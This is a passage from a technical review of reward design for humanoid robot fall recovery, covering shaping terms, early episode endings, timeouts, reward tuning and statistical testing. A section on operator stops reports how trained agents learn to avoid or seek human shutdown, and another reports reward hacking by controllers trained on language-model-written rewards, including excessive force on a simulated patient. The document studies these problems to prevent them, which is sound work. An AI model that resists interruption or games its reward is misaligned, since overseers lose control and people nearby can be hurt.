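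Potential-based terms may not speed up training much on a complex robot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares them with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid and finds that training converges only marginally faster. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to changes in their size.

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to remove potential-based terms from a reward rather than add them. The paper studies reward-robust learning, which prepares a controller for errors in the reward formula. The designer specifies a set of plausible rewards, an adversary searches it for the one under which the controller does worst, and the controller trains to do as well as possible under that reward. Many rewards in the set may differ only by a potential-based term and so rank all policies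 identically, in which case the adversary wastes effort moving between them.

Liu and colleagues' simplest example has two actions that both lead from the same state to the same next state. Each action has a reward between 0 and 1, so the possible pairs of rewards form a square. A potential-based term adds the same amount to both rewards, so only their difference affects the choice of action. Keeping one representative pair for each difference reduces the square to a line. They prove that replacing every group of equivalent rewards with one representative leaves the worst-case return of each policy unchanged.

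In larger problems, a neural network learns the scores Φ. After each batch of experience, the algorithm adjusts the network to minimise the size of the reward left after subtracting its potential-based term, using the same measure that defines the set of plausible rewards. It then trains the controller on this remaining reward. For two common types of reward uncertainty, Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm can skip the search for the worst case and get the same result by adding an entropy bonus, which favours varied actions, or a KL penalty, which discourages departures from a reference policy.

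They tested the explicit adversary on a small grid world, where removing the redundant terms led to a substantially higher worst-case return. On eight harder tasks, they used PPO with the entropy bonus or the KL penalty, with and without the new step. Each method had five training runs. The average returns on the five tasks most relevant to robots with legs or hands were:

| Simulated task | Entropy, standard | Entropy, new | KL, standard | KL, new |
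|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 2,905 | 3,215 | 2,882 | 3,249 |
| Two-legged walker | 2,862 | 3,386 | 2,677 | 3,577 |
| HalfCheetah runner | 1,387 | 1,626 | 1,583 | 3,288 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 506 | 373 | 418 |
| Hand manipulating a pen | 4,240 | 5,085 | 4,434 | 6,087 |

The new step raised the return in every case, including the three tasks not shown. The humanoid results are still weak evidence about balance. In this benchmark, the robot earns about 5 for each step it stays up, so a return of 500 means it fell after roughly 100 steps, or a second and a half.

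Another test on the walker isolates the effect of equivalent rewards. Liu and colleagues trained it with random changes to the reward that could favour walking backwards, then evaluated it with the original reward. The average return was −188 with all the learned potential-based terms removed, and fell steadily to −260 as they added the terms back in stages. By the theorem, these terms should not affect which policy is best, so the difference must come from training. The difference is small compared with the damage from the changed rewards, since the walker scored over 3,000 under normal conditions.

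The method can't remove the incentive to stumble because it changes the reward only by potential-based terms. These cancel around the loop, so a stumble that netted 8 before the change still nets 8. Reward-robust training might discourage stumbling if the set of plausible rewards includes a bonus below 2, because in that worst case each stumble would lose reward and the robot would do better to stand still. Liu and colleagues did not test a bonus that a robot could earn repeatedly. A designer who already suspects the loophole can close it more easily by dropping the bonus.

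## Episodes that end early or are interrupted

Under the basic reward, a fall ends the episode and stops the delay penalty. If recovery would take long enough, the robot can therefore get a higher return by falling immediately.

Suppose a push has tilted the robot so far that it needs 20 steps to recover. With a recovery bonus of B = 10, a penalty of c = 1 per step and a fall penalty of P, recovering returns 10 − 20 = −10, and falling after one step returns −1 − P. Training therefore favours falling whenever P is below 9, even though the robot could recover for certain. This differs from the lunge example, where the robot only risked a fall to save time, because here the fall itself raises the return.

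In general, if recovery takes T steps and a fall takes m steps, falling has the higher return when

$$P < c\,(T-m) - B$$

The failure penalty P therefore has to exceed the delay penalties that a fall would avoid, minus the bonus it would forfeit. With P = 50, falling after one step scores better than recovering if recovery takes more than 61 steps, or 1.2 seconds at 50 commands a second. For a recovery of 250 steps, the H1-2's average for getting up, P would have to exceed 239. Dropping the bonus to close the stumbling loophole raises the required penalty by 10.

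T is the time the current controller needs to recover, which early in training can be much longer than necessary. If an untrained controller takes 100 steps to recover when 20 would be enough, a penalty of 50 for falling makes falling the better choice for now. Training may then teach the robot to fall before it has practised enough to recover faster.

### Lingering for a survival bonus

A survival bonus can cause the opposite fault by rewarding the robot for delaying recovery. Suppose the robot earns 2 for each step without failure, still loses 1 for each disturbed step, and earns 10 for recovering, which ends the episode. Each disturbed step then adds 1 to the return. Recovering in 20 steps returns 30, while swaying just outside the safe set for 1,000 steps before recovering returns 1,010.

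The fault occurs only when the reward per step is positive and the episode ends on success. If the episode continues after recovery, the controller earns 2 for each safe step and 1 for each disturbed step, so a quick recovery is best again.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) calculated how strong the incentive to linger can be. They studied imitation learning, in which an algorithm learns from demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. In their example, each correct step earns R and the last correct step ends the episode. Instead of finishing, the agent can alternate for ever between a wrong step, which earns nothing, and a correct one. Finishing is worth R, and the loop is worth

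$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

The loop is worth more than finishing once γ is above about 0.62, and almost 50 times as much when γ = 0.99.

### Evidence from test tasks and simulated robots

Jena and colleagues also trained agents in small gridworlds. In the simpler ones, which ended only at the goal, agents learned to reach it even when every step earned the same negative reward. This reward acted as a delay penalty that stopped only when the agent reached the goal. In other gridworlds, the episode also ended if the agent touched lava or opened the wrong door. Imitation with negative rewards produced worse policies in these, because the agent could end the episode sooner without reaching the goal. Each result averages only three runs.

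*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two even simpler tests for algorithms that learn from people. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to keep moving between the two states in EarlyTerm+ and to end the episode at once in EarlyTerm−.

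They compared three implementations of GAIL, a common imitation algorithm. Two of them matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random actions in EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded in EarlyTerm− and failed in EarlyTerm+. Many such implementations give the final state a value of zero, so the sign of the learned rewards determines whether the agent favours ending the episode or prolonging it. An agent can then score well simply because this bias happens to suit the task.

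A hand-written reward can also lead an agent to prolong or end an episode, depending on whether the rewards are positive or negative. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved this for an ideal agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions, so certain death has a value of zero. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, staying alive is worth more than zero whenever any reward is available, so the agent avoids certain death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive has a negative value, and the agent takes any action that leads to certain death.

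Adding a constant to every reward is usually harmless, but not when the agent can affect how long the rewards continue. For the tilted robot, adding 1 to each step's reward raises the return from −10 to 10 if it recovers, but only from −1 − P to −P if it falls. Martin and colleagues note that the effect disappears if the designer sets the reward for death explicitly and shifts it along with the others. Their agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run, but their argument applies to any agent that compares returns, including the tilted robot.

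In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) showed the problem on a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The controller had a single setting, which multiplied the pendulum's angle to give the motor's torque. They penalised tilt and effort, and plotted the average penalty for every setting. When episodes weren't ended early, the best setting was about −0.1. A setting near 0 was a false optimum, better than its neighbours but not the best overall. At this setting, the pendulum hung down and the motor did almost nothing.

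Ending the episode when the pendulum tilted by more than 2 radians (115 degrees) removed this false optimum but created another at 0.5, where the motor drove the pendulum past the limit, which ended the episode and stopped the costs. Adding a survival bonus or a penalty for ending the episode reduced the problem.

The size of a survival bonus matters too. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained the simulated robot Walker2D to walk with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, with ten runs of each. They left the bonus out of the test scores to make them comparable. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. Without a bonus, the robot rarely learned a basic gait and tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never stepped forward.

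A robot that walks without falling earns the bonus of 5 too, so the bonus does not make standing still the best policy. But an untrained robot that tries to walk often falls and loses its future bonuses, so training can settle on standing still before the robot learns to walk safely. The best bonus size depends on the other rewards, so a bonus of 1 is not a general recommendation.

### Repairs and their side effects

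The tilted robot shows how each repair works. The table uses P = 5, which is too small for the basic reward, and no discounting:

| Reward | Recover in 20 steps | Fall after one step | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reward | −10 | −6 | falling |
| Failure penalty raised to 50 | −10 | −51 | recovering |
| Survival bonus of 1 per step | 10 | −6 | recovering |
| Negative totals clipped at zero | 9 | 0 | recovering |
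| Episode continues, and getting up takes 250 steps | −10 | −246 | recovering |

The simplest fix is to raise the failure penalty, P. With discounting, a designer doesn't need to know the longest recovery time, because the delay penalties add up to at most c/(1−γ), even if the robot never recovers. Any failure penalty above cγ/(1−γ), which is 99 for c = 1 and γ = 0.99, makes failure worse than staying disturbed for ever. But in the earlier example of an untrained robot on its back, lying still becomes better than trying to get up once P passes about 127, leaving a fairly narrow range of suitable values.

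A survival bonus works like a failure penalty because a robot that falls loses all its future bonuses. With γ = 0.99 and an episode that would otherwise continue indefinitely, a bonus of 1 per step has the same effect as a penalty of 100. The bonus therefore makes the robot more cautious when choosing between a risky response and a slow one.

*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trains a walking controller for two of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoids and the Unitree G1. At each step, the robot receives a survival bonus of 30 and up to 5 each for matching the commanded velocity and turning rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that falls can lose future survival bonuses with a discounted total of 3,000, which equals the undiscounted reward for 300 steps of perfect command-following. The bonus is meant to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. Part of the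 training also rewards matching recorded human motion, and that reward can become strongly negative when the robot strays far from the recording.

In simulation, the larger Atlas R1 stayed upright under some 0.2-second pushes of up to 1,400 newtons. A comparison controller without human motion data was about as robust, but it also had a survival bonus. Zhang and colleagues did not test either controller without the bonus, so its contribution to these results is unknown.

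Like Azulay and colleagues, they normally train a teacher controller first and then a student. When they skipped the teacher in another experiment, the G1 responded to a sidestep command with a few steps and then stood nearly still, similar to the standing Walker2D. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the movement and inferring it from limited information at the same time. The large survival bonus may have contributed, because the robot could safely keep earning it by standing still.

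Some code for training legged robots instead clips any negative total for a step to zero. The robot then has no negative step rewards to avoid by ending the episode, but under the basic reward clipping also removes the delay penalty, so only discounting still favours a quick recovery. The failure penalty disappears too unless the code adds it after clipping. If the reward has positive terms, clipping can hide progress. For example, a robot that straightens slightly and raises its total from −0.8 to −0.2 earns 0 both times, so it gets the least guidance in the postures from which recovery is hardest.

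Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest avoiding negative rewards by turning each cost x into a reward of e<sup>−x</sup>, which lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the cost falls. On the pendulum, this removed the incentive to end the episode, but training needed more attempts to find a good solution.

If the episode continues after a fall, the robot cannot stop the delay penalty by falling. Poddar and colleagues continued episodes this way with the H1-2, but ended them if the robot lay still for two seconds. With a delay penalty alone, the robot would do better by lying still for 100 steps, which would return −100, than by getting up in 250 steps, which would return −240. Their reward for height and their penalty for ending early discourage lying still.

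Longer episodes also have drawbacks. Ending an episode after a fall usually speeds up training greatly, because the simulator doesn't spend time on a robot lying on the floor. Hämäläinen and colleagues warn that without early endings, a humanoid can settle into resting on the ground, especially if the reward penalises effort heavily. The delay after a fall doesn't account for damage to the robot, so the designer still needs a penalty for hard impacts.

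### Why a timeout is different from an ending

Most training episodes have a time limit so that the robot practises from many starting states. The limit is a convenience for the designer, and a real robot would carry on past it. The training algorithm has to account for this when it estimates returns.

Like Q-learning and SARSA, many algorithms move their estimates towards a target y after each step, using the reward r and the estimated value v of the next state s′. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the correct target as

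$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode truly ended, for example in a fall} \\ r + \gamma\,v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout} \end{cases}$$

A common mistake is to use the first line for timeouts as well. Suppose time runs out while the robot is in a disturbed state with an estimated value of −20. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the correct target for the last step is −1 − 19.8 = −20.8, but the mistaken target is −1. The posture then looks much better than it is because the target omits the remaining delay penalties. With a survival bonus, the same mistake makes a healthy robot's last posture look almost worthless.

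The controller usually can't tell how much time is left, so the same posture receives the correct target in the middle of an episode and the mistaken one at the end, and the estimate becomes an inaccurate average of the two. Pardo and colleagues found that correcting the target greatly improved PPO on tasks without a natural time limit. A simulated one-legged hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. Reda and colleagues found that the correction also significantly improved a different algorithm, especially on robots that often reach the time limit.

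When a task has a real deadline, the time limit is a true ending. Given the remaining time as an input, the hopper learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance. This is the best policy for a race, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. For push recovery, the designer should treat the time limit as a timeout if anything that happens afterwards matters.

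Potential-based scores need the same distinction. A final state should score zero only if the return stops there. If the algorithm estimates the return beyond a timeout, the state at the timeout should keep its usual score, because the estimate still includes later rewards.

### Stops ordered by people

A person may halt a robot to protect it or someone nearby. This protective stop delays the robot, and how the designer records it can give the robot a reason to avoid or seek stops. Suppose the tilted robot is attached to a safety hoist. After one step, an operator catches it, holds it for 100 steps and releases it in the same posture, with 19 steps of recovery left. Without the stop, its return would be −10.

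| How the designer records the stop | Return | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Delay penalty continues during the stop | −110 | avoid stops |
| Failure, with P = 50 | −51 | avoid stops |
| True ending without a penalty | −1 | seek stops |
| Timeout, followed by the estimated return of −9 | −10 | none |

A simple controller can learn from being stopped without understanding what an operator is. If stops happen mostly in one part of a building, training can favour staying away from that part. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) states more generally that if a shutdown gives a return of zero, an agent gains by preventing it when its expected future reward is positive and by seeking it when that reward is negative.

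A person may want to stop a robot for reasons that the reward doesn't cover, so the robot should not learn to make such stops less likely. Interventions by an automatic recovery controller are different, because designers penalise them so that the main controller needs fewer rescues.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong use the example of a warehouse robot to explain the problem. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor work is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for an outdoor job from 1 to 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, though nobody intended the interruptions to change its task.

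The example has no delay penalty, but adding one would strengthen the effect. If each shutdown lasts 10 steps and the robot loses 0.1 per step, the average reward for an outdoor job falls to zero.

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy instead of as part of its environment. While a person is interrupting it, the robot follows a separate policy, such as standing still or stepping away from a cliff. In simplified notation, the robot's actual behaviour is

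$$\pi_{\text{actual}}(a \mid s) = p(s)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-p(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where p(s) is the probability of an interruption in state s, π<sub>stop</sub> is the policy during the interruption and π is the policy in training. The aim is for π to become the best policy for a robot that will never be interrupted again. The warehouse robot would then keep going outside, however often it rained.

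How a forced stop affects learning depends on the algorithm. In Q-learning, it does not lower the estimated value of the action before it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still converges to the policy that would be best without interruptions in a finite environment where the agent can get from any state to any other, provided the interruptions leave it enough chances to try every action. SARSA's estimates include forced actions, so it learns to avoid interruptions unless the designer modifies it.

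Designers often train legged robots with PPO, a policy-gradient method. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, such methods are not safely interruptible by default, although a simple modification sometimes helps. The correction also works only if the person's command replaces the robot's action. If the motors just stop responding, every action leads to standing still, and the interruption is part of the environment again.

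Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to bias learning. For example, if operators catch the robot whenever it staggers badly, the remaining data contain mostly staggers that ended well, which makes staggering look safer than it is.

For a recovery reward, the designer can record a human stop as a timeout, as in the last row of the table. Pardo and colleagues recommend their correction for any ending not caused by the task, which would include a stop by an operator. The correction removes the incentive only if the estimated value is accurate. If operators always stop the robot in a certain posture, the algorithm has no data on what would have happened next and can't correct a wrong estimate. Designers can reduce this problem by training the same recoveries in simulation, where nobody has to intervene.

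Removing the incentive does not guarantee that a stop will work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. It also recommends graded interventions, from slowing or pausing the agent to shutting it down completely. A humanoid also needs these intermediate steps because cutting the power to its joints while it is standing makes it fall.

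## Tuning the reward and testing the trained controller

A recovery reward has many adjustable parts: B, c and P, the hold time, the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode. Theory narrows the choices, but most designers settle them by training a controller, watching it, changing the reward and training again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Researchers rarely report the rewards that failed, as *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) points out, so each designer has to rediscover the same mistakes.

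### What goes wrong with trial and error

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design a reward in an hour-long session. Most were PhD students. The task was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent became thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Its score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added guidance to it.

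In 53% of cases, the final reward was wrong for the task, because in at least one grid layout its best policy scored differently from the intended policy. Most rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but many failed when the two were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither, which made it best to stand at the water and drink forever.

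That participant had ranked the four states from worst to best and picked numbers to match, as 83% of participants did. But training adds up the numbers over time, so a mediocre state that is easy to hold can earn more in total than a good one that the agent loses reward on the way to. A designer who gives a leaning robot a small positive reward, because leaning is better than lying on the floor, can make the same mistake.

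The researchers also tested whether the rewards suited only one learning algorithm. They retrained agents with every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did better than their submitted one with at least one of the three algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. Their threshold was low, as a difference of about 4 steps per 200-step episode counted as better. They also did not test the algorithm settings the participants had chosen.

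A larger experiment without participants gives stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. In a test of different algorithms, one reward had a total score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. These results come from a single grid world, but they suggest that a designer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor should retest the values of B, c and P.

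Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. For recovery, the first definition could be a fixed limit on falls and a fixed target for recovery time. The designer can then adjust B, c and P freely, because the controller is judged against that limit and target.

### Eight checks on the formula

Some faults are visible before training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and proposed eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning. The right-hand column applies them to recovery:

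| Check | Question for a recovery reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a way of recovering, such as upward speed, instead of the result? |
| Order of preference | Does a fall ever have a higher return than a slow recovery? |
| Risk tolerance | How many extra falls does the reward accept to save a second? |
| Loopholes | Can the robot earn more by getting into trouble? |
| Missing outcomes | Does a violent impact cost nothing if the robot gets up afterwards? |
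| Redundant terms | Do two terms penalise the same outcome? |
| Trial and error | Did the designer change the definition of the task to make training easier? |
| Incomplete description | Has the designer written down the discount factor, the control step and the rules for ending episodes? |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the published rewards, and seven of these preferred the crash. For the risk check, they looked for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have equal returns:

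$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

By the researchers' rough estimate, all nine rewards allowed the car to crash more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver, and even the strictest allowed 2,000 times as many crashes. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

For the careful step and the lunge, this equation gives the same limit as the earlier formula for acceptable risk. With P = 50, a lunge is acceptable under the reward if it fails no more than 6.7% of the time. A designer who would accept only 1% can calculate that P must be 390 without training a controller.

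These checks become harder as the reward function grows. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages any undesired behaviour. Comparing a few recorded runs is more manageable. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gave 11 practitioners a score for how closely a reward's ranking of runs agrees with a person's ranking. The score helped most of them choose better rewards, and six took longer without it and still chose worse ones. Someone must judge the runs to produce the score. For *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a follow-up on a simulated Moon lander, one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips.

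### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this tuning. In a typical system, the model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions. The system trains a controller with each, and the model uses the results to write better ones. This is still trial and error, but with many more trials than tuning by hand. *DrEureka* (2024) also had the model choose the ranges for domain randomisation.

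*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods and tested 30 of their design choices, only four of which clearly helped. It also found that controllers with high scores could still behave badly. In simulated walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written programs, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much. In another task, a simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons. The only raters were two of the researchers, but the force measurement doesn't depend on their judgement.

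A second model that watches videos of the robot may miss such faults. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) used a video model to find differences between the requested gait and the robot's movement, so that a language model could correct the reward. They compared their method with earlier ones on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. For trotting, a video model scored the new method 4.67 out of 5 and an older method 4.61. A measurement based on survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness scored the new method 86.8% and the older one 9.8%. The researchers switched off random pushes for these gait tests, so the results don't measure recovery.

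In *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent had to write a visual reward that detects whether a zip tie is fastened. People recorded examples of success and failure for testing, and the agent could study its errors but could not train on these examples or change how the score was calculated. A recovery designer can likewise reserve a set of pushes and starting poses for testing. Because repeated corrections can fit the reward to the test, a safer approach is to also keep a final set whose results stay hidden from both the designer and the model during tuning.

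### Why a high return does not mean a safe controller

The return combines falls and delay into one number, so it can't show how often the robot falls. With B = 10, c = 1 and P = 50, compare two controllers:

| Controller | Recovery time | Falls | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 steps | none | 5 |
| Hasty | 2 steps | 5%, each after 2 steps | 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 52 = 5 |

Both controllers have the same return, but only the hasty one falls. If it fell 4% of the time, it would have the higher return.

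The return also depends on the reward that the designer is tuning. Lowering P raises the return of any controller that sometimes falls, even if its behaviour stays the same. If the reward gives a bonus for every recovery, a robot that deliberately stumbles and recovers can have a higher return than one that stands safely.

Four separate measurements avoid these problems. The first is the failure rate, the share of disturbances that end in a fall or collision. The designer should test the controller as the robot will run it, with random exploration switched off if it will be off in normal operation.

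The second is the full distribution of recovery times, with falls included. Suppose the steady controller faces 100 pushes and recovers from 90 of them in 40 steps each and from the 10 hardest in 200 steps each. Its mean recovery time is 56 steps. If the hasty controller also takes 40 steps for the easier pushes but falls on the 10 hardest, its mean over successful recoveries is 40 steps, so it looks faster. The time within which the robot recovers from 95% of all pushes is more informative. It is 200 steps for the steady controller, while the hasty one never reaches 95%. The median and the 99th percentile are useful too, since a robot that usually recovers in a second may occasionally take ten.

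The third measurement is how often the robot leaves the safe set without being pushed, which the designer can count over an hour of running. A failure rate per disturbance doesn't reveal this, because a robot that stumbles constantly but almost always recovers has a low rate. Falls per hour of normal work reflect both how often the robot stumbles and how likely it is to fall each time.

The fourth is performance under disturbances absent from training, such as pushes on other parts of the body, pushes during a recovery, unfamiliar floors and a different simulator. The simulated iCub, for example, coped much worse with pushes to the chest than with pushes to the pelvis, where it had been pushed in training.

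### How many trials are enough

A robot that never falls during a test may still fall in use. If the true probability of falling is p, the chance of seeing no falls in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a fall | Highest failure rate still plausible |
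|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The G1 that Lu and colleagues trained stood up in all 20 hardware attempts on open ground. By this calculation, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. For 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1% with no falls and about 1.6% with one.

Whether a 1% chance of falling per disturbance is low enough depends on how often the robot is disturbed. At 20 disturbances an hour, a robot faces 160 in an eight-hour shift and has an 80% chance of falling at least once.

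The slowest of 59 recoveries is an upper limit on the 95th percentile of recovery time with 95% confidence, while the same limit on the 99th percentile needs 299 recoveries. Comparing two controllers takes far more trials. If one falls after 2% of pushes and the other after 1%, a standard test needs about 2,300 pushes per controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is easy in simulation but seldom practical on a real humanoid.

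The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Repeating the same push from the same posture in a simulator without randomness gives the same result every time, so 300 repetitions count as one trial. Even 300 varied pushes test only one trained controller. To learn whether the reward reliably produces good controllers, the designer also has to repeat the training with different random seeds.

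Tuning can also make test results misleading. Suppose a designer tries 20 rewards, each of which produces a controller with a true failure rate of 1%. Each controller has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a fall, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63%. If the designer picks that controller and reports its perfect score, the score understates its failure rate. The designer can avoid this by running a fresh set of trials after the last change to the reward.

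### A benchmark of noise, steps and impulses

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) worked mainly on cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. They trained controllers without added disturbances, then tested them with five kinds. White noise varies randomly at every control step, as readings from a jittery sensor do. A step disturbance, such as a load placed on the robot, starts suddenly and stays, while an impulse, such as a shove, lasts only two control steps. The other two were repeating waves. The researchers added each kind to the controller's observations, its commands or the forces on the pole.

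One study compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and SAC, with two that train against an adversary, RARL and RAP, and found that the ordinary ones did about as well. PPO withstood impulses on the pole best and scored almost perfectly with step disturbances of up to 5 newtons in its commands. An impulse in the observations hardly affected any controller, but repeating waves in the observations quickly made all of them fail. These results date from 2022 and cover particular versions of four algorithms on a simple task, so they are a poor guide to choosing an algorithm for a humanoid today.

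The method of testing is more useful than the ranking. By varying the size, shape and location of a disturbance, a designer can find where the controller starts to fail. But a recovery test should measure falls directly. Glossop and colleagues divided each episode's return by its length, so a controller that balances the pole almost perfectly for 100 steps and then drops it can score nearly as high as one that balances it for all 250.

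Their controllers generally did best when trained without noise, even if the test included noise. Training with noisy observations reduced the score to almost zero. The researchers suggest that the controllers could not learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and the noise at the same time. White noise acts at every step, whereas simulated robots that are pushed during training have time to recover between pushes, so the result does not necessarily conflict with that practice.

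### Calculating the risk in a welding cell

When a system has few enough states, a designer can use a model checker to calculate the probability of failure instead of estimating it from trials. A model checker is a program that takes a list of states, actions and probabilities and works out which outcomes are possible and how likely they are. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, used a model checker called PRISM to design a safety controller for a factory cell where a person works with a robot arm and a spot welder.

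One hazard arises when the operator comes close to the welder while it is running. The model contains three probabilities for it:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The operator enters the cell although the machines are active | 10% |
| The range finder fails to detect the operator | 5% |
| An accident follows if the controller doesn't respond in time | 20% |

If the controller always responds in time to a hazard it detects, and nothing else can go wrong, the chance of an accident per opportunity is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001. The full model also tracks where the operator is, what each machine is doing and which safety mode is active.

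When the range finder detects the operator, the controller switches off the welder, stops the arm and tells the operator to leave. Work resumes once the operator has left. The model tracks risk, nuisance and productivity with separate rewards. While the hazard is present, for instance, a welding step adds 10 to the risk total and moving the arm to the welder adds 5. Each action in the emergency stop adds 2 to the nuisance total.

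PRISM then searched for the best policy under three objectives. The first maximised use of the controller's ability to reduce risk while finishing the work. This was meant as a stress test, because the controller can reduce risk only when someone is in danger. The second maximised productivity while finishing the work. The third used only rewards attached to the safety controller's actions.

The researchers measured accident freedom, the probability that the cell returns from a dangerous state to a safe one without an accident. This is close to the probability of recovery for a robot that has lost its balance. They built seven versions of the model, adding one hazard or type of accident each time. In three versions, all the objectives gave 100%. The averages in the other four were:

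| Hazards and accident types | Maximum use of the safety controller | Maximum productivity | Safety controller's rewards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 29% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| 7 | 94% | 72% | 100% |

Gleirscher and Calinescu attribute the lower figures to competing rewards, since productive actions by the operator and machines could earn more than letting the safety controller act. A recovery reward faces the same competition when the robot earns task reward while unstable. The percentages weight every dangerous state equally, however common it is, so 72% does not mean that 28% of shifts end in an accident. The search also chose some of the operator's and machines' actions, so the table doesn't measure the safety controller alone.

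The calculation is exact for the model, but the model may be wrong. Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from the factory, so the probabilities are their "best guesses". In the simple calculation, the chance of an accident doubles if the range finder fails 10% of the time instead of 5%. The model divides the workplace into four areas and assumes that operators make mistakes but don't deliberately cause harm. The researchers had not yet turned the policy into working software or tested it in the real cell.

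A humanoid has too many joint angles and speeds for a model checker to list every state. But a designer could use one to analyse the decisions around a recovery controller, with a few states such as walking, recovering, waiting for help and fallen. The designer would estimate the probabilities of moving between these states from trials, and could then calculate, for example, how a faulty trigger affects the number of falls in a year. The result would be only as reliable as the trials.

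### Guarantees for learned controllers

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, calculate a guarantee without specifying the probabilities in advance. They train a neural network to predict the robot's next state. They then use conformal prediction, which compares the network's predictions with 1,000 recorded runs to find a margin of error wide enough to contain 90% of whole runs. Finally, they predict the robot's path from each of 2,000 new starting states and count a start as verified only if every state within the margin is safe.

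With V verified starts out of N, the probability of staying safe over the tested number of steps is at least

$$\left(\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

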